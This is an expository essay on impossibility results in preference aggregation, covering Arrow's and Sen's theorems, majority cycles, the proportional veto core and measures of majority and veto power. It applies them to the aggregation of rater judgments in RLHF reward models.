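# Impossibility results for proportional and minority-protecting preference aggregation

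## Rankings, majority cycles and two kinds of fairness

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective result, such as a winning candidate, a committee, a budget or a ranking of policies. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, began in eighteenth-century France, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda proposed rival ways of counting ranked ballots. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few conditions that any decent voting method should meet and proved that no method meets all of them. Researchers have since proved many similar results, including a good number about how much say a minority of a given size can have and which outcomes it can block. The same questions now arise in AI, because developers train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree.

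A *profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings or, where it makes no difference who holds which ranking, the share of people who hold each one. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every profile it accepts into a collective result. An *axiom* is a condition on the rule, for example that an option never wins if there is another option that everyone prefers to it. Despite the name, people are free to reject an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that Arrow called such conditions "value judgments" and thought some of them undesirable at times.

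An impossibility theorem shows that no rule, including any yet to be invented, can satisfy all of a given list of axioms on every profile. Every rule therefore breaks at least one axiom on at least one profile, but the theorem does not show how often such profiles occur or which axiom to give up. A rule might violate an axiom on one unusual profile and still satisfy all the axioms in every election anyone ever holds.

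This obstacle arises only when there are three or more options. For two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of vote (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

### Two profiles

Two small examples show most of what can go wrong. In the *60/40 profile*, 60 people rank a over b over c, and 40 people rank b over c over a. In the *three-way cycle*, three equal groups (33 people each in the table) have the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b.

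| | 60/40 profile | Three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60 to 40 | 66 to 33 |
| b against c | 100 to 0 | 66 to 33 |
| a against c | 60 to 40 | 33 to 66 |
| People who rank a, b, c last | 40, 0, 60 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Borda scores of a, b, c | 120, 140, 40 | 99, 99, 99 |

In the 60/40 profile, option a beats both b and c. An option that a majority prefers to each other option is a *Condorcet winner*, and *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to choose such an option with certainty whenever one exists. The *majority criterion* is weaker and requires only that an option win if more than half the voters rank it first. Any such option is also a Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule meets the majority criterion. But a rule can meet the majority criterion without being Condorcet-consistent. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, meets it because an option with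 more than half the first places always has the most. Now suppose 34 people rank x-y-z, 33 rank y-z-x and 33 rank z-y-x. Plurality elects x, although 66 of the 100 people prefer y to x and y is the Condorcet winner.

*Pareto efficiency* rules out choosing an outcome when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the 60/40 profile it rules out c, since all 100 people prefer b to c. Of the two remaining options, a is the majority's favourite, but b has the higher *Borda score*. An option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Option a gets two points from each of the 60 and none from the 40, for a total of 120. Option b gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140.

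The three-way cycle has no Condorcet winner. Two thirds of the people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so whichever option wins, two thirds prefer the same other option. The majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual's ranking does. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three rankings, held by different groups of the same size. A rule that treats all people alike and all options alike must therefore declare a tie or draw lots.

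How often such cycles arise depends on how preferences are distributed among voters. If every ranking of three options is equally likely and people choose theirs independently, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is a little under 9 per cent, and it grows with the number of options. Real preferences are not random in this way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. So a conflict between axioms that arises only in cycles may matter less in practice than one that arises even in the 60/40 profile.

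### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules whose result is a collective comparison of every pair of options. The set of people and the set of options are fixed and finite, and people may rank options as ties. The conditions, in the form that is now standard, are these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
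- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair of options in every profile.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

Arrow's theorem: if there are at least two people and more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

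Pairwise majority voting meets all of these conditions except social ordering, which fails when majority preferences form a three-way cycle. D’Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet’s paradox to Arrow*, gives a short proof that the pattern of rankings behind this cycle makes other rules fail too. The proof assumes three options and no ties in people's rankings.

Suppose a rule meets weak Pareto and independence and never produces a cycle. By independence, whether x ends up above y depends only on which people prefer x to y. A group is *winning* if x ends up above y when exactly its members prefer x to y. A preliminary step shows that the same groups are winning for every pair of options, and that if a group is not winning, the group of everybody else is. This step uses profiles where everyone agrees on one of the three comparisons among three options.

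The whole population is a winning group, by weak Pareto. Now choose a winning group W with no smaller winning group inside it, and suppose W has at least two members. Split it into two parts, W1 and W2, and let R be everyone outside W. Give W1 the ranking a-b-c, R the ranking b-c-a and W2 the ranking c-a-b. These are the rankings of the three-way cycle, though the groups may now differ in size. The collective result follows pair by pair:

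- The people who prefer a to b are W1 and W2, together W. So a goes above b.
- The people who prefer b to c are W1 and R. Everybody else is W2, which is a part of W and so not winning. Hence W1 and R together are winning, and b goes above c.
- The people who prefer c to a are R and W2. By the same reasoning, with W1 in place of W2, c goes above a.

That is a cycle, which we assumed the rule never produces, so W can have only one member. Suppose this person is not a dictator. Then some winning group G leaves the person out. Let the person rank c-a-b, the members of G b-c-a and all the rest c-b-a. The person alone puts a above b, G puts b above c, and everyone ranks c above a. This is again a cycle, so the person must be a dictator.

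Majority voting is the special case in which the smallest winning groups are bare majorities, and splitting one of them reproduces Condorcet's example. If a committee's chair has extra votes, the winning groups change but the construction still works. The cycle then appears in the weighted result, whether or not the unweighted majorities also form one. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended the argument to rankings with ties and strengthened it by showing that, for some profile, the cycle includes every option, so none can be ranked first.

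At least one condition must therefore be given up or weakened, and theorists have tried each. Relaxing social ordering gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that if only collective indifference may fail to be transitive, the remaining rules are oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed group holds a veto. Richer ballots help more. If people grade the options and agree on what each grade means, ranking by the median grade meets the corresponding conditions. Numerical measures of welfare also help if they can be compared between people. Most ranked voting methods in use give up independence.

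The Borda score violates independence, as the 60/40 profile shows. Suppose the 40 people move a from last place to second, so that they now rank b-a-c. Nobody has changed their mind about a and b, yet a now beats b by 160 to 140 and replaces it as the winner. Gerry Mackie has objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the condition relies on an ambiguity in the word "irrelevant", since it bars information about options that are on the ballot and that voters care about. The objection has some force here, because the only hint in the rankings of how much the 40 people dislike a is that they place it below even c. Anyone who wants to count last places against an option needs this kind of information.

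Rules that use such information are open to manipulation. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Under Borda scoring b wins the 60/40 profile, 140 to 120. If 20 of the 60 people report a-c-b instead of their true a-b-c, the two options tie at 120, and with one more such ballot a wins. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule accepts every profile, always picks a single winner and can elect at least three different options, then it is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. But manipulators need good information about other people's ballots, and for some rules finding the best false ballot is computationally hard, so manipulation need not be common.

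### Preferences along a line

People's actual preferences may make the remaining condition, unrestricted domain, unnecessary. Suppose the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, they never produce a majority cycle.

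If people are lined up by their favourite options, the favourite of the person in the middle beats any option to its left in a majority vote. The middle person prefers it, and so does everyone whose own favourite is at the same point or further right, because the option to the left is further away from them in the same direction. Together they are more than half. The same holds for options to the right, so the median favourite is a Condorcet winner. Removing it and repeating the argument with the remaining options gives a complete majority ranking.

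With three options, preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. In the three-way cycle each option is last for somebody, so no such arrangement exists. In *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Morreau (2025) recommends checking this as an exercise. Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that is also enough to prevent cycles. It requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, that nobody ranks second, or that nobody ranks third. The three-way cycle fails this condition too, since each option takes each place once.

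The 60/40 profile is single-peaked when the options are ordered a, b, c, because nobody ranks b last. On single-peaked profiles, pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions (with an even number of people, one fixed extra ballot settles ties), and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median favourite is also strategyproof. Here the median favourite is a, which 40 of the 100 people like least. If that is a problem, majority cycles are not the cause.

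### Influence and protection

The 40 could complain that they had no influence, since the result is the same as if the 60 had voted alone. They could also complain that they find the outcome very bad. People often confuse these two complaints. *Proportionality* addresses the first by giving each group influence that matches its size, and *minority protection* addresses the second by avoiding outcomes at the bottom of a group's rankings.

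*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) defines minority protection precisely for the simplest ballots. If each voter names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins, the majority criterion holds. If each voter names a least favourite and the option with the fewest votes against it wins, a *minority criterion* holds. With n voters and m options, this means that an option ranked last by more than n/m voters never wins. No lower threshold would work for every profile, because voters might divide into m equal groups, each with a different last choice. This happens in the three-way cycle, where each option is last for exactly a third of the voters, so the criterion excludes no option.

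In the 60/40 profile the threshold is 33⅓, and 40 people rank a last, so the minority criterion excludes a. Pareto efficiency excludes c, which leaves b. But the majority criterion requires a, so the two criteria conflict. In the cycle, by contrast, the majorities contradict one another and the minority criterion excludes no option. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Moulin later extended vetoes from individuals to groups, letting each group block a share of the options in proportion to its size, which yields the proportional veto core.

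If a lottery is allowed, the proportional answer is instead to select a with probability 60 per cent and b with probability 40 per cent. Each group then has influence in proportion to its size, but the 40 people still face a 60 per cent risk of their worst outcome. Choosing b for certain removes that risk but gives no weight to the larger group's first choice. Protecting a group from its worst outcome also does not necessarily give it influence. If the 40 people ranked b-a-c, choosing a would avoid their last choice, but they would still have no effect on the result.

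"Proportional" in the proportional veto core means that a group's size determines how much it can block, not how much of what it likes it gets. Rankings are also a poor measure of harm, since the 40 people would cast the same ballots whether they dread a or think it slightly worse than c. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2018) also relies on rankings alone. It compares voting rules by the share of voters a group needs to secure one of its preferred candidates and the share it needs to block the candidates it ranks lowest. Most rules that make majorities strong also make blocking easy. Borda scoring is one of three exceptions. It gives majorities relatively little power and groups considerable power to block, which is consistent with its choice of b in the 60/40 profile.

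### The form of the result

How far these aims conflict depends on what the group is choosing. A single winner cannot be divided, so in the 60/40 profile either a or b wins and one group does not get its first choice. Committee seats can be shared, so if a, b and c are parties, a can get three of five seats and b two. The probabilities in a lottery or the money in a budget can be split exactly 60 to 40. Dividing the budget means both projects get built at a smaller scale, whereas after a lottery one group has everything. A collective ranking also has second and third places, but in the 60/40 profile either a or b must still come first, unless they tie.

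The last form is the *reward model*, which is used to train AI systems. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a function that gives each possible answer a number, higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* stresses that the people making the comparisons may disagree about which answer is better. Fitting the reward model still combines their judgments into a single scale, so it is an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one. Because numbers always fall into an order, perhaps with ties, no reward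 model can reproduce the three-way cycle. If majorities of two thirds prefer answer a to b, b to c, and c to a, any numbers the developers assign to the answers will fail to match at least one of those majorities.

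## Individual rights against unanimous preference: Sen's theorem

Liberal societies usually protect the smallest possible minority, a single person, with rights rather than extra votes. These rights let people decide some personal matters for themselves, whatever everyone else prefers. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen started from the familiar complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see them white. Sen proved that such rights can conflict even with a preference that everybody shares, including the people who hold the rights.

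### The theorem and the book

A person is *decisive* over two options x and y if the rule always defers to that person between them. When the person strictly prefers x to y, the rule never chooses y while x is available, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. The options here are complete descriptions of how things might be, and x and y should differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of their walls. Sen's conditions are these:

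- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule chooses something for every possible profile.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the rule never chooses y while x is available. This is Arrow's weak Pareto condition, applied to choices.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options.

No rule meets all three conditions. They could be met together if there were only a single right to protect, because a rule that always followed the right-holder's ranking would respect both that right and unanimity.

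Sen's example concerns a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Let a be the outcome in which nobody reads the book, b the outcome in which the prude reads it and c the outcome in which the lewd reader does. The prude ranks a over b over c, and would rather read the book than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader ranks b over c over a, and would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy making the prude read it more.

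- Outcomes a and b differ in whether the prude reads. The prude is decisive and prefers a, so the rule may not choose b.
- Outcomes a and c differ in whether the lewd reader reads. The lewd reader is decisive and prefers c, so the rule may not choose a.
- Both prefer b to c, so by unanimity the rule may not choose c.

The conditions put a above b, b above c and c above a, so every option is ruled out. This cycle arises without a majority vote. The two rankings are those of the 60/40 profile, in which a beats both other options and majority voting produces no cycle. If one of the 60 has the final say between a and b, and one of the 40 has the final say between a and c, the same cycle appears. The profile is also single-peaked, which was enough for majority voting to avoid Arrow's impossibility but does not prevent this cycle.

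The same construction works whenever the two protected pairs share one option. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they conflict whenever they disagree about it. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, covers pairs with no option in common. Person A ranks W, X, Y, Z and is decisive over X and Y, while person B ranks Y, Z, W, X and is decisive over Z and W. Unanimity puts W above X and Y above Z, A's right puts X above Y, and B's right puts Z above W, which creates a cycle through all four. The cycle also arises in a larger society if everyone else prefers W to X and Y to Z. The proof does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it requires only that the rule choose at least one option, not that it rank them all.

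The book is a slightly awkward example. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object that with a single copy somebody has to allocate the book, so the two people cannot decide for themselves. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) likewise notes that the two private spheres are not independent, since at most one person can read the book.

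A second copy, which lets both read, removes this flaw but not the conflict. Suppose the prude ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as nobody reads, only the prude reads, only the lewd reader reads, and both read. The lewd reader ranks them as both, only the prude, only the lewd reader, and nobody. Whatever the other does, the prude prefers not to read and the lewd reader prefers to read. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, because if each chooses freely, only the lewd reader reads, although both would prefer that only the prude did.

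The conflict arises because each cares more about the other's reading than about their own. If both cared most about their own reading, they could never both prefer another result to the one free choice produces, since any other result would go against the main wish of at least one of them. Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle. Most critics replied that Sen had misdescribed rights.

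### Rights that people can bargain away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that a person's rights are theirs "to use or bargain away" (quoted in McQuillin and Sugden, 2009, *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*). His example borrows its characters from a Gilbert and Sullivan operetta (full rankings in Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004, *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism*). Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, then the Judge, and would least like to stay single. Edwin would most like both of them to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her happily married to the Judge.

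This is the book example again, with Edwin as the prude. Edwin has a right to refuse marriage, Angelina has a right to marry the willing Judge, and both would rather she married Edwin than the Judge. On Gibbard's view, Edwin will waive his right, because if he used it Angelina would marry the Judge. By the same reasoning, the prude agrees to read the book. Karni (1976) notes in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that rights reformulated in this way are consistent with unanimity and with unrestricted preferences.

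The drawback of Gibbard's solution is that a right no longer guarantees its holder anything in particular, because what it secures depends on what other people want and can threaten. McQuillin and Sugden adapt a case from Friedrich Hayek in which a worker's only possible employer is a mineowner who wants employees to attend a certain church. If freedom of worship is alienable, the worker can sign it away to get the job. If it is inalienable, the worker may stay away from church whatever the contract says. Gibbard's solution works only for alienable rights, and many people think the most important rights are inalienable.

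Bargains also need to be enforced. In the version with two copies, the prude would still rather not read after promising to, and the lewd reader would still rather read, so someone would have to supervise what each does in private. The rule does not encourage honesty either. Gardner (1980) treated it as a game in which people choose what preferences to report, and showed that the equilibrium can differ from the outcome of sincere reports.

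Barrett and colleagues doubt that there was ever a real cycle, because it comes from combining three separate choices, each between two options. With all three options open, Edwin and Angelina agree to marry and violate nobody's rights. Pattanaik and Xu describe a weaker kind of right that fits this view, under which a person is decisive between two options only when no others are available. The theorem then fails, since a rule could choose a from a and b, c from a and c, b from b and c, and b when all three are open. But the prude's right not to read would then lapse whenever giving the book to the lewd reader was also an option.

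### Rights as limits on the choice

Nozick thought the mistake was using rights to rank outcomes. He held that rights instead "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". If I have a right to live in New York or in Massachusetts and choose Massachusetts, every outcome in which I live in New York is excluded, and the collective choice is among the outcomes that remain.

With two copies of the book, the prude's decision and the lewd reader's decision leave society nothing to choose. There is no contradiction, but both of them prefer another outcome to the one that results. Nozick therefore gives up the guarantee that a unanimous preference prevails. This does not trouble him, since he takes Sen's result as further evidence that holding society to any fixed pattern requires continual interference with what people choose to do.

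Later theorists made the idea precise with *game forms*. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. A person has a right when they are permitted certain actions and others are forbidden to take certain actions against them. The best argument for this approach is an example by Wulf Gaertner, Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, which Pattanaik and Xu retell. Two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. With person 1's shirt listed first, person 1 ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, white-white, blue-blue, white-blue, blue-white, and person 2 ranks them white-blue, blue-white, white-white, blue-blue. Neither knows the other's preferences, so each picks the colour whose worst possible result is least bad, which is white for both.

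Person 2 would have preferred white-blue, which differs from the result only in person 2's own shirt. If person 2 is decisive over that pair, the result violates a right under Sen's condition. But person 2 chose the shirt freely, and it is hard to see what complaint anyone could have. I think this rules out decisiveness as a general definition of a right, though it doesn't remove the inefficiency in the two-copy example, which is itself a game form.

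Game forms have their own trouble with motives. Freedom of religion forbids an employer to fire a worker for being Muslim, but not to fire a Muslim worker for other reasons, and a bare list of actions cannot distinguish the two. Pattanaik and Xu also imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted, where a wife stays at home and her husband would punish her for going out alone. They see no actual violation of her right if she would have stayed at home anyway, but they do see one if she stays because she is afraid. The actions are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing her preferences after all.

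Donald Saari and Anne Petron instead interpret the cycles as a sign that one person's choice seriously harms another. In the book example, exercising either right moves the other person from their first choice to their last. One of their remedies makes a person decisive only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. That restores consistency, but a right would then fail when other people object most, which is when someone needs it to practice an unpopular religion or read an unpopular book.

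### Mishra's application to language models

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied the theorems of Arrow and Sen to RLHF, treating the people who compare answers as voters. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all raters equally. This does not follow, because Borda scoring and many other rules treat all raters equally and violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

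Mishra's practical recommendation, that developers publish the rule they use, survives this objection, because the rule can decide the result. In one of the paper's examples 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45 per cent rank them 2-3-1 and 25 per cent rank them 3-1-2. Plurality picks output 2. Eliminating output 3, which has the fewest first places, and transferring its votes picks output 1. (Mishra attaches the two winners to the wrong rules.)

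The illustration of Sen's theorem has a more serious fault, because it shows no conflict between individual rights and unanimous preference. Output 1 calls a political party fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 says that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, rater A ranks them 3-1-2 and rater B ranks them 2-3-1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which gives the consistent ranking 2-3-1. Choosing output 2 respects both of B's decisions and also unanimity, since the only preference A and B share is for 3 over 1.

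The intended conflict arises if A instead decides between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. Then 1 goes above 2, 2 above 3 and, by unanimity, 3 above 1. But it is hard to justify giving A the final say on whether a model used by everybody calls a party fascist.

Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any model trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem is much weaker, because it guarantees a failure only on some profile, and a rule can honour everyone's rights in separate spheres if it gives up unanimity. A model that always followed one user's ranking would be unfair, but it would not be misaligned with that user. One fixed answer cannot satisfy two people who want different answers, but this is true regardless of Sen's theorem.

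Mishra instead proposes "narrow" alignment, with separate models for particular tasks or groups. The theorem needs only two people, so making the group smaller does not avoid it. Narrow models help to the extent that their users agree, or at least do not care much about one another's private affairs.

### Whether a model's answers fall in a private sphere

According to *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), Sen's notion of liberalism is sensible when the options specify personal matters, such as the colour of someone's wallpaper. If a developer must choose one answer for all users, replacing that answer with another changes what everybody reads, so no two options differ only in one person's private matters. Nobody therefore has a protected pair, and minimal liberalism does not apply. Disagreement about the shared answer is instead a problem of majorities and minorities.

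If the model can answer different users differently, however, an option is a full list of who receives which answer, and two options may differ only in what one user receives. Plausible examples are differences in language, length and tone, or a user's wish not to encounter racist language in a classroom, which Mishra mentions. Sen's conflict can then arise if users care enough about each other's answers. His example carries over unchanged if explicit stories that a model writes on request replace the two copies of the novel.

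However, some personalised answers, such as instructions for a weapon or a false rumour about a neighbour, are not private because they affect people outside the conversation. Saari and Petron's test handles such cases well, provided that mere disapproval of what someone else reads does not count as a strong externality. Political answers are harder to classify, because what one person reads about a party is largely that person's business, but the same slant across millions of conversations could change an election.

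Ordinary RLHF does not draw these distinctions. Raters mostly compare answers that somebody else will receive, and a reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer gives the same score whoever is asking. Even on pure matters of taste, users have no more say over their own conversations than any rater has. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a series of papers on RLHF's undesirable properties, including that it gives minority groups too little weight. Giving these groups more weight would still not give an individual user the final say. Nozick's approach would do so by letting users settle the private features of their own answers and aggregating preferences only about the rest.

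## A single winner: the majority's favourite against the minority's veto

When one outcome binds everybody, such as a budget or a peace settlement, the rule cannot reserve a private sphere for anyone. It can still give a minority some protection by letting groups strike out the outcomes they find worst. Dennis Mueller proposed one such procedure, voting by veto, in 1978. Each of n people makes one proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and people take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. This leaves one of the n + 1 options, which is nobody's last choice. In 1981, Moulin extended the procedure to groups and to any number of options.

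### The proportional veto core

In an election with n voters and m options, Moulin lets a group T veto

v(T) = ⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1

options, where |T| is the number of people in the group and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the largest whole number strictly below the group's proportional share of the options. The group *blocks* an option x if there is a set B of options such that

- every member of T prefers every option in B to x, and
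- m − |B|, the number of options outside B, is at most v(T).

The members could then veto everything outside B and be sure of something they all prefer to x. The *proportional veto core* consists of the options that no group blocks. As Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, put it, no group should be able to use its vetoes to guarantee an option that every member prefers to the winner. (The 2020 preprint of *Computing the proportional veto core* prints the second condition as "less than v(T)". Its own example contradicts this, because a single voter with one veto blocks one of five options there.)

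In terms of shares, a group with 30 per cent of the voters can exclude an option if its members all rank a little over 70 per cent of the options above it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar illustration when it recommends the core for choosing among AI-written statements.

In the 60/40 profile, the 40 people's share is 3 × 40/100 = 1.2 options and the 60 people's share is 1.8, so each group has one veto. The 40 block a because they prefer both b and c to it, and the 60 block c because they prefer both a and b to it. Nobody blocks b, because the 40 like it best and the 60 would need two vetoes, against b and c, to secure a. The core is therefore b alone.

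Yet a is the first choice of 60 people and the Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks from the core must therefore violate both the majority criterion and Condorcet consistency. The profile is single-peaked, so the conflict remains even when majority cycles are ruled out.

Giving minorities a weaker veto would not remove the conflict either. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) points out that, under the majority criterion, more than half the voters can make any option win by all ranking it first, even if the rule uses the full rankings. So no group smaller than half can guarantee that an option loses.

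The conflict requires at least three options and a large enough minority. With two options, a group smaller than half has a share of less than one option, so it has no veto and the majority gets its way. With three options, the minority must be larger than a third. If the split were 67 to 33, the 33 would have no veto and the 67 could veto both b and c, leaving only a in the core.

The better winner in the 60/40 profile depends on what the options are. *Computing the proportional veto core* suggests choosing *a* if they are candidates for president, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge *b*'s initiatives. If they are meeting times, *b* is better, since *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. A veto makes most sense where the losing side can refuse to take part or would suffer badly.

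### Why something always survives

Moulin proved that the core is never empty, and a procedure called voting by veto tokens shows why. Each option starts with t copies and each voter with r vetoes. The values of t and r satisfy rn = tm − g, where g is the greatest common divisor of m and n, so there are g fewer vetoes than copies. Voters use their vetoes in any order. Each veto removes one copy of the voter's least-liked option that still has copies, and every option with a copy left at the end wins.

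For the 60/40 profile, we can give each voter two vetoes and make 67 copies of each option, for a total of 200 vetoes and 201 copies. The 40 minority voters have 80 vetoes, enough to remove all 67 copies of a. The 60 majority voters have 120, enough to remove all 67 copies of c. The voters use their remaining 66 vetoes on b, which keeps one copy and wins.

Suppose that an option x wins although some group T blocks it with a set B. Members of T like everything in B better than x, so they never veto anything in B while x still has a copy. All of their r|T| vetoes therefore fall outside B. At most v(T) options are outside B, and for suitably large r and t, r|T| vetoes are enough to remove every copy of v(T) options. No copy of x could then be left, which contradicts the assumption that x wins. Any winner is therefore in the core, and there is always a winner because there are more copies than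 vetoes.

The −1 in Moulin's formula serves the same purpose as the minority criterion's threshold of more than n/m voters. In the three-way cycle, each group of 33 has a share of exactly one option, and one veto each would eliminate all three options. The formula therefore gives a group of 33 no veto. Two groups together have one veto, but they agree on only one comparison, such as b over c, and would need two vetoes to block an option on that basis. All three options therefore survive. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that Moulin showed a veto proportional to a group's size to be the strongest possible if at least one option must always remain.

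Adding one person with the ranking a-b-c breaks the tie. The groups then have 34, 33 and 33 members. The 34 now have one veto and block c. The 67 people who prefer a to b have two vetoes and block b. The 33 who rank a last still have none, so a is the only option left.

With many voters, the core often contains several options. If every ranking is equally likely, an option is in the core when fewer than n/m people rank it last. Each option has about an even chance of this, so on average about half of them are in the core. *Computing the proportional veto core* therefore adds a rule called *veto by consumption* to choose among them. Every option starts at the same size, all voters eat at the same speed from whichever remaining option they like least, and the last option to disappear wins. This treats all voters alike, whereas with tokens the order of voting can decide between options in the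 core. In simulations with 100 voters and three options, the rule left 1.01 winners on average.

### Weaknesses of the veto

Protecting everyone from their worst outcome can produce an outcome that everyone dislikes. Suppose four people choose among five options. Each of the first four options is a different person's last choice, and all four people rank the fifth option second from last. Each person has one veto (5/4, rounded up, minus 1) and uses it on their last choice. The core then contains only the fifth option, although for each excluded option, three of the four people prefer it to the fifth.

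Dong and colleagues describe an election of this kind, in which almost all voters approve almost all candidates, yet the core contains only a candidate whom nobody approves. They ask voters to rank the candidates and state which ones they find acceptable, and they propose an Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a minority's power to block a candidate depends on how many people approve of that candidate. This repair seems sensible, but it needs information that rankings do not contain.

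The core also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add an option d to the 60/40 profile and everybody ranks it last. The 40 people's share rises from 1.2 options to 1.6, so they still have one veto, but they now need two to block a, because they would have to veto d as well. The core becomes a and b. If d is instead a near-copy of a that everybody ranks just below it, the 40 can block d but not a, while the 60 now have two vetoes and block b. This leaves only a in the core, which is worse for the 40. A majority that controls the nominations can therefore get around the minority's veto by adding options.

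A group must also largely agree on what it dislikes. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) lets a group block an option only if that option, together with every option that at least one member ranks below it, makes up a smaller share of all options than the group does of all voters. Each additional option that any member ranks below it raises the required size of the group by n/m. A group can sometimes avoid this by leaving out dissenters. If one of the 40 moves a up to second place, the other 39 can still block it, but if seven do, the remaining 33 cannot.

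### Majority power and veto power

Kondratev and Nesterov's two measures allow a comparison with other rules. *Majority power* is the share of voters that a group must exceed to guarantee that one of k options wins when all its members rank those k options at the top. *Veto power* is the share it must exceed to guarantee that certain options all lose when all its members rank those options at the bottom. A lower figure means a more powerful group.

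| Rule | Elect a shared favourite (3 options) | Block a shared last choice (3 options) | Block a shared bottom pair (4 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Black's rule | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Borda scoring | 66.7% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Proportional veto core | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Votes against one option | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the highest Borda score. The rule in the last row elects the option with the fewest votes against it.

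Under the veto core, a group needs more than (m − k)/m of the voters to secure one of its k favourites among m options, because it has to veto all the others. With four options, a group therefore needs more than 75 per cent of the voters to secure a single shared favourite. The more options there are, the larger the majority that a minority can block.

Letting each person vote against one option protects people from a single bad outcome as well as the veto core does, but it fails completely when there are two. Suppose there are four options, and 98 of 100 people rank x third and w last, so they vote against w. Of the other two people, one votes against y and one against z. Nobody votes against x, so it wins, although 98 people prefer both y and z to it.

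Borda scoring chose b in the 60/40 profile, as the veto core does, but the table shows that the 40 cannot rely on this. Borda scoring guarantees that a group can block its last choice only if the group has more than half the voters. If 21 of the 40 ranked c above b, while all 40 still ranked a last, b would score 119 points and a would win with 120. Under the veto core, the 40 would still block a however they ranked b and c.

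Kondratev and Nesterov count the veto core, Black's rule and Borda scoring as the exceptions that combine easy blocking with weak majorities, and they recommend Black's rule to societies that care about minorities. This recommendation is hard to accept if "minority" has its ordinary meaning of fewer than half the voters. Black's rule elects every Condorcet winner, so it elects a in the 60/40 profile, and it would still do so if the minority ranking a last grew to 49 of 100 voters. Its high veto power helps groups of more than half the voters.

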